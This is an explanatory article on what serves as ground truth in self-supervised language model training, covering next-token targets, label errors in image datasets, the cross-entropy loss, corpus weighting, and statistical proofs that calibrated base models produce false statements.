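# Ground truth in self-supervised language model training: what counts as the reference when no labels are given

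## How a language model is trained on text without labels

In machine learning, ground truth is the reference against which developers score a model's output. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots like ChatGPT, learns mostly from raw text such as books, web pages, forum posts and computer code. At each position in the text, the model predicts what comes next, and the training program compares that prediction with what the text actually contains there. The text itself provides the reference, and nobody marks beforehand which statements in it are true. Researchers call this self-supervised learning, to distinguish it from supervised learning, in which people supply the answers.

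### Labels and the people who supply them

To train a model to name the object in a photograph, a developer collects photographs, and an annotator picks a class for each one from a fixed list, such as "pier" or "fountain". This class is the label. In *Know Your Self-supervised Learning*, Ozbulak, Lee and colleagues (2023) write the label as a row of numbers, one per class, with a 1 for the annotated class and a 0 for the rest. Engineers call such a row one-hot. The model takes in the photograph and returns a row with a probability for each class. A formula called the loss compares the two rows and gives a number, which grows as the model's probability for the labelled class shrinks. The training program then adjusts the model's internal settings slightly to lower the loss, and repeats the process with more photographs.

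Practitioners call the label the ground truth. The label is a record of somebody's judgement, chosen from a list that somebody else drew up, and the loss compares the model's output with that record rather than with the world itself. In ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, the label can be only loosely connected to what a photograph shows. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) reports that when a photograph contains several of the listed things, the search query that fetched it typically determined which one became the label.

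Some of these labels are wrong. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, checked the test data of ten widely used collections of images, text and audio. An algorithm flagged examples whose labels seemed unlikely given a trained model's predictions. Five crowd workers then reviewed each flagged example, except in the two largest collections, where only a sample was reviewed. A label counted as an error if fewer than three of the five agreed with it. By this count, an average of 3.3% of the labels were wrong, ranging from 0.15% in MNIST (handwritten digits) to 10.12% in QuickDraw (quick sketches). In the ImageNet validation set, which researchers commonly use as a test set, 5.83% were wrong (2,916 of 50,000). These figures are lower bounds because nobody checked the examples the algorithm didn't flag.

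Volkov and colleagues later reviewed all 50,000 images with seven annotators they had trained. They found about 12% of the original labels incorrect. A third of the images had more than one valid label, and 3.8% showed nothing from the list. This error rate is not directly comparable with the earlier one, because the later team examined every image and also rewrote many class definitions as it went. It had to rewrite them because some questions, such as whether a toy gun counts as a gun, had no answer until someone on the team decided one. Other questions had a factual answer that was hard to find. The team identified the species of one snake by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah.

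Wrong labels are more common in tests that collect difficult images. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) estimates that 36% of the images in one such test, ImageNet-Hard, are mislabeled, or 44% after correcting for the judges' own mistakes.

Northcutt and colleagues examined the test images whose wrong labels crowd workers had corrected. On those images, larger models agreed with the original labels more often than smaller models did, and with the corrected labels less often. The mistakes in such collections are mostly systematic, because people repeatedly confuse the same pairs of classes. A more capable model can therefore learn these mistakes from the reference labels along with everything else, and become worse at identifying what is in the picture.

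### One sentence, split into tokens

Text is plentiful, but labelling it is slow. *Self-supervised learning* (2021), a Meta AI essay by Yann LeCun and Ishan Misra, calls supervised learning a bottleneck because nobody can label everything in the world. Next-token prediction avoids this bottleneck by using the token that comes next in the text as the correct answer.

Take a sentence that somebody typed in a forum post: "The capital of Australia is Sydney." The capital is in fact Canberra, but nothing in the procedure depends on that. A program called a tokenizer first cuts the sentence into tokens, the units that a model reads and predicts. A token can be a word, part of a word, a space or a punctuation mark, as the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka explains. To keep things simple, let each word here be one token and the full stop another, which makes seven. The training program then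 lines the sequence up against itself, shifted by one place:

| Position | Input token | Target token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The | capital |
| 2 | capital | of |
| 3 | of | Australia |
| 4 | Australia | is |
| 5 | is | Sydney |
| 6 | Sydney | . |

Seven tokens give six predictions. At position 5, the model can use "is" and the tokens before it, while a mask hides all later tokens.

Each target has the same one-hot form as the label of a photograph, but with an entry for every token in the model's vocabulary. At position 5, "Sydney" gets a 1 and every other token gets a 0, including both "Canberra" and "banana". The model assigns a probability to every token, and the loss at that position depends only on the probability it gave to "Sydney". Training works the same way as for the image classifier, except that the target comes from the data instead of an annotator.

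Suppose that at position 5 the model had put nearly all its probability on "Canberra". At position 6 it still receives "Sydney" as input, because training always feeds the model the real preceding text, regardless of what the model predicted. This is called teacher forcing, a term that Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, credit to a 1989 paper by Williams and Zipser. It makes training fast because the whole text is known in advance, so the program can score every position in one pass. If the forum post goes on to describe the parliament building beside Sydney Harbour, teacher forcing also trains the model to continue the mistake as the post's author did.

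Unlike in training, a model generating text has no real continuation to use, so each token it picks becomes part of the input for the next one, and errors can accumulate. Bachmann and Nagarajan calculate that with a 1% chance of error at each token, the chance of at least one error in 200 tokens is about 86%. Critics often cite this kind of arithmetic against next-token prediction. Bachmann and Nagarajan reply that it concerns only generation and assumes that training has already produced an accurate predictor, which they think is the more doubtful step.

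A small puzzle tests that step. A map has several roads leading out from a central point, and the model must write out the route from the centre to a given goal. During training, the model has the true route so far in its input, so it can find almost every step by looking up which point comes after the last one. Only the first step, the choice of road, requires looking ahead to the goal, and the revealed part of the answer doesn't help with that. Both architectures tested, the Transformer (the standard design for language models) and an alternative called Mamba, failed on new maps of the same kind. Training the model to predict several tokens at once, without showing it the earlier part of the answer, solved the problem in some settings. The puzzle is deliberately minimal, and it gives little evidence of how often ordinary text causes the same trouble. But it does show that a model can fail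 to learn the underlying task even when the reference is unambiguous and correct at every token.

In a masked variant, the training program hides some of the words in a passage, and the model predicts them from the words on both sides. Google's BERT is the best-known model trained this way. In Meta AI's example, "The (blank) chases the (blank) in the savanna", a good model spreads its probability for the first gap over "lion", "cheetah" and a few other predators. The target is again the word the writer used.

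### Where the method and the name come from

The method is much older than its name. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), the mathematician Claude Shannon asked a person to guess an unfamiliar passage one letter at a time. After each wrong guess, the person learned the right letter and continued from the correct text, which is teacher forcing with a human in place of the model. A guess was right if it matched the next letter, whether or not the passage was true. In one passage, the guesser got 89 of 129 letters and spaces right. Shannon wanted to measure how predictable English is, so he also described an ideal predictor, which guesses letters in order of their probability in English given the preceding letters.

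Researchers began training neural networks on the same task in the 1980s. Jeffrey Elman designed a network that predicts the next element of a sequence from the current element and a memory of earlier ones. Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1988), in *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks*, trained it on strings from a small artificial grammar and found that it could learn to recognise perfectly which strings the grammar allows, without being given the rules. This is an early case of a network learning more than how to predict the next item from prediction alone, though every string in its training data followed the grammar.

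Virginia de Sa's 1993 paper *Learning Classification with Unlabeled Data* contains an early use of the term "self-supervised". In her example, the sight of a cow has no label but often occurs with a moo, so a program that processes the sound can supply a label for one that processes the image, and vice versa. She tested the idea by feeding recordings of ten vowels in pairs to two networks, each of which used the other's guesses as labels. In the best arrangement, they classified 79% of the vowels correctly, compared with 80% for a related method that used real labels. A next-token target cannot be wrong in the way these guessed labels could, because it is the token that appears in the text.

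The name "self-supervised" caught on much later, between 2018 and 2020 according to Ozbulak and colleagues, who note that most earlier papers on such methods called them "unsupervised". In 2016 LeCun compared intelligence to a cake whose bulk was unsupervised learning, and in a 2019 talk he changed the word to "self-supervised". Meta AI's essay explains that "unsupervised" suggests the model gets no feedback, when it gets far more than in ordinary supervised learning. In the forum post, for example, every token tests a prediction. *Rethinking supervised learning* (2020) argues that these methods are formally a kind of supervised learning. This seems right mathematically, and the table above supports it, but the argument leaves out where the targets come from, which matters more for the question of truth than the form of the loss.

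### Three things "the reference" can mean

Bachmann and Nagarajan use "ground truth" in a single paper to mean both the actual tokens of an answer and the probability distribution from which whole sequences come. The everyday sense of the phrase is a third candidate for what a language model is measured against.

One is the token that came next. At position 5 of the forum post it is "Sydney". This is a fact about one document.

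Another reference is the corpus distribution, which is how often each continuation follows each context in the training text, as the developer has sampled and weighted it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "The capital of Australia is" occurs 1,000 times in the corpus, followed by "Canberra" 700 times, "Sydney" 50 times, and other words ("a", "not", "home") the remaining 250 times. Because the same context recurs with different targets, training as a whole pulls the model towards giving "Canberra" a probability of 70% and "Sydney" 5%. These proportions depend partly on the developer's choices, such as dropping forum posts or counting encyclopaedia pages three times.

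The last is the state of the world. Canberra is Australia's capital no matter how anyone weights the corpus, and no quantity in the training procedure represents that fact.

The next token, the facts about Australia and the corpus distribution give different standards for judging a model on the forum post. A model that gives "Sydney" a probability of 1 at position 5 matches the next token and has zero loss there, but it is wrong about Australia. If it were certain of "Canberra" instead, it would be right about Australia but have the highest possible loss at that position. A model that matches the corpus distribution exactly has made no mistake measured against the corpus, yet it would complete the sentence with "Sydney" one time in twenty if it picked each token at random according to its probabilities.

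Auditing the targets could not fix this either. Volkov and colleagues could call a snake's label wrong because the label was supposed to name the animal in the photograph. The target "Sydney" is only supposed to record what the forum user typed, so it is correct even though the post is wrong. Any information about the world that a model gets from next-token training therefore depends on what the people who wrote the text knew, how often they wrote it down, and what they got wrong.

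### Base models and post-training

This kind of training produces a base model. When asked for the capital of Australia, a base model may answer, or it may continue with four more quiz questions, because many web pages list quiz questions one after another. Raschka points out that next-token prediction does not directly provide labels for factual correctness, helpfulness or instruction following, and that these qualities depend on the data, the model's capacity and later training stages.

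In those later stages, called post-training, developers train the base model further on demonstrations of good answers, on people's preferences between answers, or on answers that somebody has checked. With demonstrations, the objective is still to predict the next token, Raschka notes, although developers may count the loss only on the tokens of the response and not on the user's question. The text differs from earlier training text because its author wrote it as an example of how to answer. Preferences and checked answers bring back labels in the full sense, since they attach an outside judgement to what the model produces. These judgements can contain mistakes, as the ImageNet annotators' did.

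Most people only use models that have been through both stages. When a chatbot names Canberra as Australia's capital, users cannot tell from the answer alone whether it learned this by predicting raw text or from someone's later correction. To find out, researchers have to test the base model.

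## What the training loss rewards

The base model with the best possible score would be the one that reproduces the corpus distribution exactly, errors included. This follows from the loss formula alone, by a short proof that doesn't depend on whether the text is true.

### The two parts of the loss

Developers train language models with a loss called cross-entropy. At each position, the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the target token, measured in nats. It is 0 when that probability is 1 and 0.693 when it is one half, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) writes the overall loss as the plain average of these values over all positions.

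Take one context, such as "The capital of Australia is". Let p(x) be the share of cases in which token x follows it in the corpus, and q(x) the probability the model gives to x. The average cost in this context is

L = −Σ p(x) ln q(x)

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. Adding and subtracting Σ p(x) ln p(x) does not change the value, but it lets us rewrite the loss as

L = −Σ p(x) ln p(x) + Σ p(x) ln [p(x)/q(x)]

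The left-hand sum is the entropy of the text, which measures how unpredictable the next token is even to someone who knows all the frequencies. Training cannot change this sum because it doesn't contain q. Training can reduce only the right-hand sum, which is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of the model from the corpus distribution.

The divergence is never negative, because ln z ≤ z − 1 for any positive z, with equality only at z = 1. Substituting q(x)/p(x) for z, multiplying by p(x) and summing over tokens gives Σ p(x) ln [q(x)/p(x)] ≤ Σ [q(x) − p(x)] ≤ 0, and the divergence is the left-hand sum with its sign reversed. It is zero only when q equals p for every token. The lowest possible loss is therefore the entropy, and only a model that matches the corpus distribution reaches it.

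Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, call the entropy the irreducible loss and the divergence the reducible loss. They define the divergence as between "True" and "Model", where "True" means the distribution the data come from, which includes false sentences as well as true ones. They estimated the irreducible loss for small images by extrapolating from models of increasing size. They could not get a meaningful estimate for language, so they could not tell from a language model's loss how much of that loss was reducible.

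Most passages of a few dozen words occur only once in any corpus, so the token that follows each one has a frequency of 100%, and a model could get the lowest loss on its training text by memorising it. Developers therefore also measure the loss on text they kept out of training. The proof still holds for new text if p stands for the frequencies that the same sources would produce in the long run. To approach those frequencies, a model has to treat similar contexts alike.

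### Seventy documents against thirty

Suppose 100 documents answer the same question, 70 with A and 30 with B, and nothing earlier in the text shows which answer is coming. The table gives the loss for models that assign different probabilities to A and the rest to B.

| Probability on A | Cost when the text says A | Cost when the text says B | Average loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
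| 70% | 0.357 | 1.204 | 0.611 |
| 90% | 0.105 | 2.303 | 0.765 |
| 99% | 0.010 | 4.605 | 1.389 |

The loss is lowest when the model gives A a probability of exactly 70%, where the slope of the loss, −0.7/q + 0.3/(1 − q), equals zero. The loss there, 0.611 nats, is the entropy. The model that puts 99% on A has a loss 0.778 nats higher, and the whole difference is divergence. Its loss is even higher than that of a model that has learned nothing about the question and splits its probability evenly. This holds even if A is true and the 30 documents are wrong.

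Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, likewise describe the optimal base model as the one that matches its training distribution. They note that large corpora contain many factual errors, which base models may replicate, but consider this too obvious to treat formally. Most of their paper is devoted to proving the less obvious claim that base models should be expected to make errors even when the training text contains none.

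### Knowing who is writing

Now suppose that 60 of the 100 documents are encyclopedia articles, of which 57 say A, and 40 are forum posts, of which 13 say A. A model that can tell the two kinds apart should put 95% on A in an article and 32.5% in a forum post. Its loss is 0.199 nats on the articles and 0.631 on the posts, for an average of 0.371. The posts are slightly harder to predict than the full set was, but the average loss falls by 0.240 nats. As Cagnetta and colleagues note, conditioning on more context never raises the entropy.

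The model achieves this gain by recognising who is writing. If A is true, it has learned that encyclopedias are more reliable than forums on this question. If B is true, the encyclopedias share a mistake that most forum users avoid. The loss is the same in both cases because the counts are the same.

Developers usually discard information about where a document came from, so a model has to infer it from the wording. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) tested giving the model this information directly. They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of educational web text and put each document's web address before its text. The loss covered the document but not the address. Models given the address predicted the text better from the start of training. Neither topic labels nor a score for educational quality made a noticeable difference, although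 a reader who cares about truth might find such a score more useful than the address.

*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) offers an explanation, using the example of web pages about Tim Cook, the head of Apple. A page's address helps a model distinguish a meme from a biography or a financial report. Tests with scrambled addresses indicated that the main role of addresses is to group documents by source, since scrambling removes information about a site's reputation but preserves which documents belong together.

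Not all studies find that metadata helps. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) cites earlier work in which metadata did not lower the training loss, and its own experiments show that it can hurt performance when the prompt is short. Fan and colleagues also saw no clear benefit on test questions when the prompt had no worked examples. Knowing the kind of document helps with the 100 documents because of how they were constructed, but in real text the gain depends on how much the opening lines already reveal.

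### The developer sets the frequencies

Developers decide how often to sample each source, whether to remove duplicates, and how many times to repeat a document. Applied to the 100 documents, such decisions change the best answer for a model that cannot tell articles from posts:

| Treatment of the corpus | Count for A | Count for B | Best probability on A |
|---|---|---|---|
| As collected | 70 | 30 | 70% |
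| Articles counted three times | 184 | 36 | 84% |
| Posts counted four times | 109 | 111 | 50% |
| Posts dropped | 57 | 3 | 95% |
| Duplicates removed (20 of the 27 posts for B are copies of one post) | 70 | 11 | 86% |

A model that can tell articles from forum posts responds differently. Counting the articles three times does not change what it should predict in a forum post, because the proportions within the posts stay the same. Removing the duplicate posts does change it, even though no one has changed their mind about the question or checked the answer. This leaves 13 posts for A and only 8 for B, so the best probability for A in a forum post rises from 32.5% to 62%.

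The technical report *Olmo 3* (2025) describes these choices for a family of openly documented models. The main training stage used 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic PDFs, code and other text. A further stage used a 100-billion-token mix of the developers' highest-quality data, mathematics and code problems, general-knowledge questions and instructions. The reference changes between these stages because the second mix has its own frequencies.

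Labels also influenced the choice of training text. To compare possible data mixtures, the Olmo developers trained small models and measured how well they predicted correct or human-written answers to test questions. The training itself was still next-token prediction, but the developers had chosen the text partly for how well it helped models predict those answers.

Text that models produce can also enter the corpus. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) argues that if a model generates a lot of text that ends up in its own training data, learning from that text only confirms the model's existing biases.

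### A fact and a comma

The loss formula averages over positions, weighting each one equally. If a 500-token article contains one date, and a model raises its probability for that date from 10% to 90%, the average loss falls by 0.0044 nats. Raising the probability of each of five commas from 60% to 93% lowers the loss by about as much.

Although every token has equal weight in the loss, some tokens influence training more than others. The adjustment at each position grows with the gap between the model's probabilities and the target, so a comma that the model already predicts with near certainty has little effect. Tokens that are hard to predict can therefore have more effect, but they include typing errors and invented names as well as facts. *Rho-1* (2024) tracked the loss of individual tokens during training and sorted the tokens by whether their loss fell, rose, stayed low or stayed high.

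In natural text, nobody can say exactly which tokens the facts determine. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, built an artificial corpus where this is possible. It describes a world of 1,000 entities, each with ten facts, in sentences of two fixed forms. One states a single fact and the other combines two. With invented names, a combined sentence might read "Ada's mother's birthplace is Leeds." It calls for seven predictions:

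| Text so far | Next token | What determines it |
|---|---|---|
| Ada | 's | The sentence form |
| Ada's | mother | Open: any of Ada's ten relations may follow |
| Ada's mother | 's | Open: "is" may also follow |
| Ada's mother's | birthplace | Open: any of her mother's ten relations may follow |
| Ada's mother's birthplace | is | The sentence form |
| Ada's mother's birthplace is | Leeds | The facts |
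| Ada's mother's birthplace is Leeds | . | The sentence form |

The facts determine the next token only at "Leeds", so a model that knows them can reach zero loss there. At the three open positions, a model gets the lowest loss by reproducing the training frequencies, including accidents such as which of the mother's relations appeared after Ada's name. Reproducing these accidents lowers the loss by 2.03 nats per combined sentence compared with a model that knows the facts but treats all entities alike.

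The open positions also affected how well the models could use the facts. Zhang and Chen asked them to combine facts when the linking entity, like Ada's mother, had never played that role in training. The best design trained on every token peaked at an average accuracy of 78% and then fell to 49%. The same design trained only on the final answer reached 99% and stayed there. During the decline, the models still recalled both facts but failed to combine them. Making the training frequencies even did not prevent the decline, and its mechanism remains unknown. Because these models were tiny and the sentences rigid, we can infer little about commercial systems from the size of the effect.

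The facts determine "Leeds" only because the corpus has no errors. If some sentences gave Ada's mother a different birthplace, the answer would become another open position, and a model would again get the lowest loss there by giving each birthplace a probability equal to its share in the corpus.

### What writers know and the text leaves out

People often write from information that doesn't appear in their text. Someone who writes "The last ferry leaves at 22:15" may have looked at a timetable. A model trained on the sentence gets only the preceding words as input, and it learns that a definite time comes next. If it has no information about this ferry, it can match the corpus by spreading its probability over plausible times. But when it generates text, it has to pick one time, and the resulting sentence reads just like one written by someone who checked the timetable.

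People who don't know when the ferry leaves seldom write a sentence announcing its departure time, so the training loss does little to reward predicting "I don't know" at that point in the sentence. A good predictor that lacks the information needed for an answer therefore spreads probability over many specific answers.

Ortega and colleagues analyse a game with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens that box. A model learns from records that show the expert's choice and what was inside, but not what the expert knew. It correctly learns that the expert picks each box half the time and always finds the prize.

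When the model then has to choose for itself, it picks a box at random, in line with the records. Having picked box 1, it predicts with certainty that the prize is there, because in every record the opened box held the prize. The real chance is one half, because the model's choice, unlike the expert's, is not evidence about where the prize is. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion.

In a longer version of the game, a noisy expert chooses among five slot machines, one of which pays out more often than the others. Ortega and colleagues show three runs of a model that treated its own earlier choices as evidence, and in two of them it settled on the wrong machine. In three runs where the model learned only from its payouts, it found the best machine each time.

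The ferry sentence works the same way. Once the model has produced "22:15", that time is part of its input. People who wrote a time in the training data usually had a reason for it, so the model may continue as if 22:15 were correct and say that there is plenty of time for dinner.

To correct this, Ortega and colleagues propose that a model should treat its own output as a choice that reveals nothing about the hidden facts. This training requires an expert who responds to the model's own attempts by showing what the expert would have done. A fixed collection of text can't provide these responses, and they describe learning from recorded examples alone as an open problem. Their argument is theoretical, and they did not test it on real language models. They expect the problem to be small when the visible text reveals most of what the writer knew, which suggests it should matter most for obscure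 details.

### Prediction, world knowledge and mistakes

A model can still learn a great deal about the world, and a common argument is that it must. Suppose a travel diary records that a train left at 9:40 and took 55 minutes, so it arrived at 10:35. A model that predicts such arrival times well in diaries it has never seen cannot have memorised every combination, so it must in some way add times. Similar reasoning applies to chess games, recipes and medical case notes, since a model gets a lower loss by capturing any constraint the world places on what people write.

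Bachmann and Nagarajan point out that the probability of any sequence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before. A sufficiently powerful next-token predictor can therefore represent any distribution over text, however much knowledge went into producing the text. But training may not find such a predictor, as their route-finding puzzle shows.

Henighan and colleagues describe the reducible loss as the information that remains "to be understood" by a model, and they have some evidence that even its last small portion matters. They trained models to generate images, then trained the same models to classify photographs. Larger models kept getting better at classification even where the loss on generating images had nearly levelled off. This supports a link between prediction and useful knowledge, although the classification training relied on labels.

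However, good prediction equally requires a model of people's mistakes. Suppose a corpus contains school worksheets with the sum 17 + 15, and four in ten pupils forget to carry the one and write 22. To get the lowest loss, a model has to recognise a pupil's worksheet, predict which wrong answer this slip produces, and give 22 a probability of 40%. A model that always gave 32 a probability of 99% would have a higher loss.

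A model may acquire knowledge by predicting text, but it doesn't follow that the model will state that knowledge. If the correct answer to a sum is 32 and forgetting to carry gives 22, working out either answer takes most of the same arithmetic, so predicting the mistake may even help a model learn to add. For the model to state the correct answer, something has to favour that answer over the common mistake, and the loss does so only where writers do. Correct arithmetic may still have an advantage because a single rule covers so many cases, a possibility that researchers have tested with deliberately contradictory text. But even the best possible base model would answer the same sum with 32 almost every time in an accountant's report and with 22 four times in ten on a pupil's worksheet.

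## What true examples alone cannot teach

If a developer could remove every false sentence from the training text, including the pupil's 22 and the forum post's "Sydney", a model that matched the remaining text exactly would state only truths. But an exact match would take far more text than anyone has. A real model has to estimate the corpus distribution from a sample, and Kalai and colleagues prove that a good estimate usually produces false statements.

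A model that answers every question with "I don't know" never makes an error, and neither does one that only recites sentences from its error-free corpus. Both predict new text poorly, so a proof that base models make errors has to use the fact that training rewards prediction.

### From judging statements to producing them

The proof considers only plausible strings, not gibberish, and divides them into valid strings (V) and errors (E). For example, "Ada was born on 3 March" belongs to either V or E. All training text comes from V. The model's error rate, err, is the probability that it generates a string from E.

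Kalai and colleagues then define a second task, which they call Is-It-Valid. A classifier receives a string and has to decide whether it is valid. Half the test strings come from the same source as the training text, and the other half are random picks from E. The share of wrong decisions is err_iiv. Any language model can do this job, because it assigns a probability to every string. If that probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, the string counts as valid, and otherwise as an error. The two error rates are related by

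err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Let A be the set of strings whose probability is above the threshold. Then δ is the gap between how often the model generates a string from A and how often new text from the source contains one.

The proof starts from the classifier's mistakes, which are valid strings outside A and errors inside A. Each half of the test has a weight of one half, so 2·err_iiv equals the chance that a new true string falls outside A plus the share of E that lies inside A. Every error inside A has a probability above 1/|E|, so the model generates such errors at least as often as that share. The chance that a new true string falls outside A differs by δ from the chance that the model generates something outside A. Anything the model generates there is either an error or a valid string. Each valid string outside A has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so together they account for at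 most |V|/|E|. Combining these results gives the bound.

In an invented example, a text source picks one of 1,000 people at random and correctly states that person's birthday. With 365 possible dates, there are 1,000 valid strings (V) and 364,000 errors (E), so |V|/|E| is about 0.003. The training text covers 500 of the people.

| Model | Is-It-Valid error | δ | Lower bound on err | Actual err |
|---|---|---|---|---|
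| Spreads its probability evenly over all strings | 50% | 0 | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Puts 50% on the 500 known birthdays and spreads the rest over all dates for the other people | 25% | 0 | 49.7% | 49.9% |
| Puts 90% on the known birthdays and spreads the rest in the same way | 25% | 0.4 | 9.7% | 10.0% |
| Recites the known birthdays only | 25% | 0.5 | None | 0% |

The reciting model makes no errors, but its δ is large because it only generates statements about the 500 people it has memorized facts about, and half of all new true statements are about other people.

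### Why training tends to make δ small

The model that puts 90% of its probability on the known birthdays makes far fewer errors than the one that puts 50% on them, but it predicts new text less well. Half of the new statements concern people who did not appear in its training text, and it assigns those statements only 10% of its probability, so its average loss is 0.51 nats higher. If training shifts probability from the known birthdays to the guesses until each group has 50%, the loss falls and the error rate rises from 10% to 50%.

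The same reasoning works in general. Multiply the probability of every string in A by a factor s, then rescale all the probabilities so that they again sum to 1. If p(A) is the share of new text that falls in A and q(A) is the model's share, the loss changes by

−p(A) ln s + ln[1 + (s − 1) q(A)]

At s = 1, the slope of this expression is q(A) − p(A), and its absolute value is δ. So if δ is not zero, some small rescaling lowers the loss. A model flexible enough to make this one adjustment should finish training with a small δ.

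Kalai and colleagues describe δ as a measure of calibration, the agreement between a model's probabilities and how often things happen. It is a weak measure because it tests that agreement at only one threshold. The model that spreads its probability evenly has a δ of zero, even though it contains no information about anyone's birthday.

The argument concerns the loss on new text. A model that only memorised its corpus could keep a large δ, but its loss on held-out text would be infinite, because it gives half of the true statements a probability of zero. Published measurements suggest that base models are often well calibrated.

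### Facts that appear only once

The bound is useful only if somebody can estimate how often the classifier fails. Kalai and colleagues do this for what they call arbitrary facts, where each question has one correct answer, picked at random and independently of the others. Knowing Ada's birthday, for example, doesn't help predict Ben's. The training text answers each question either correctly or with "I don't know".

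A question is a singleton if the training text gives its answer exactly once. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of singletons divided by the number of training examples, N. With a probability of at least 99%, any learning method ends up with

err ≥ sr − 2/|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where |E_c| is the number of wrong answers to a question, or the smallest such number if questions differ. For birthdays it is 364. Take a singleton rate of 20%. With 100 million training examples, the lower bound before subtracting δ is 0.2 − 0.005 − 0.015, or about 0.18. With one million examples the third term grows to 0.118, and the bound drops to about 0.08. Below roughly 330,000 examples it is negative and rules nothing out.

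For small samples, the proof guarantees a lower minimum error rate, but models trained on them don't necessarily make fewer errors. Kalai and colleagues also give a calibrated method whose error rate, with 100 million examples, would be at most about 20.1%, so for large corpora the singleton rate is close to the lowest error rate a calibrated model can achieve.

The facts a model has read matter to its errors because they can be used to estimate how much the corpus is missing. The singleton rate is the chance that a randomly chosen example from the corpus contains a fact that appears nowhere else in it. This rate estimates the chance that the next new example will be about something the corpus doesn't contain. The statistician I. J. Good published this estimate in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing. A model may remember every singleton perfectly and still get the birthdays of people outside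 its corpus wrong.

The result builds on *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024), which studied a setting with no questions and no option to answer "I don't know". Its example is a post saying that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. If half of such posts report something that appears only once in the corpus, a calibrated model can be expected to make up about half of the lunches it describes. Kalai and Vempala found no comparable statistical reason for errors in facts that follow a rule, such as 572 being less than 120,523, or in facts that the corpus repeats.

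This leaves out invented references, one of the best-known failures of language models. A published article's title usually appears in several places, such as its author's CV and various indexes, so few titles should appear only once in the training data. Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited model capacity may be responsible instead. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) adds that the later paper names both missing knowledge and the reward for guessing as causes of false answers, but includes no experiment to separate the two.

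The Is-It-Valid bound covers some errors that more true text would not fix. For example, a model that can use only the last two words of "She lost it and was completely out of" sees "out of" and cannot tell whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow. If "he" and "she" are equally common, it gets at least half of these sentences wrong, however many correct ones it has read. Kalai and colleagues put letter counting in the same category. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one.

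### Film records and invented biographies

The theory predicts that a corpus with more one-off facts leads to more false statements, even if everything in it is true. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested this with records of real films, each listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. They varied how often records were repeated and trained bigram models, which choose each entry based only on the one before it, on 10,000 records at a time.

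As the share of facts that appeared once rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false records in the output rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%. The slope of one half is compatible with the bound, which subtracts miscalibration, because miscalibration also rose. But Miao and Kearns found that the exact relationship varied with the type of model and data, and they treat the formula as a qualitative guide. A bigram model also chooses the year from the genre alone, so its short memory must cause some of the errors. Models with longer memories made fewer errors, although the overall pattern held.

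Miao and Kearns then fine-tuned four small language models, two versions each of T5 and GPT-2, on 10,000 invented biographies. When fewer of the biographies appeared only once in the training data, the models again made fewer false statements and learned faster.

Miao and Kearns also deliberately made the models miscalibrated. In the smallest T5 model, giving 5% of the biographies ten times the weight late in training cut false statements by about 40%. The extra weight taught the model no new facts. Miao and Kearns think it made the model more likely to generate biographies it had learned well and less likely to generate uncertain ones. The model's accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same, whereas without the extra weight it would have kept improving slowly.

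In the GPT-2 models, whose design is closer to that of current chatbots, late repetition increased the number of false statements, while early repetition reduced it by 8–10%. The experiments therefore support the link between rare facts and errors better than they support any particular remedy. Kalai and Vempala, whose theory the experiments tested, reviewed the paper for publication.

### Is calibration really the cause?

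Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that under Kalai and Vempala's assumptions, a model mostly cannot escape the errors that calibration would force on it by being badly calibrated. They use "innovation" for any output that doesn't appear in the training text, and prove that a model that innovates at all will almost certainly produce some falsehoods too. For example, the model that puts 90% of its probability on known birthdays is badly calibrated, but one in ten of its statements is still false. Only a model that never says anything new is sure to avoid falsehoods, however large the corpus.

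The proof assumes that, given the training text, every statement absent from it is equally likely to be true. This is a strong assumption because it excludes inference. Someone who has learned to add can work out that 3,127 + 4,866 = 7,993 without having seen that sum, and has much better reason to believe it than to believe 7,994. The result therefore doesn't apply to arithmetic, but it does apply to lunches and birthdays, where nothing a person has read helps with the next case.

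Das and Srivastava also ran an experiment in which the assumption probably fails. They trained simple models on 2,350 customer reviews and had people and four language models judge whether each generated text could be a review. The share of texts judged not to be reviews closely followed the share that was new. This is weak evidence about truth, since a text can look like a review and still be false.

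In this framework, as they point out, a "fact" is just a statement that the source of the training text can produce. The bound would therefore be the same for a corpus of consistent stories about an invented town, and a model trained on it would "hallucinate" by giving a character the wrong birthday. The theorems measure how well a model can keep to statements its source could produce, which is the same as telling the truth when the source states only truths.

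A model can also avoid errors by abstaining. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that answers questions using a database of answers and a calculator, and responds "I don't know" to everything else. It never states a falsehood, and it can give the results of sums that nobody has written down. They conclude that false statements are inevitable only for base models.

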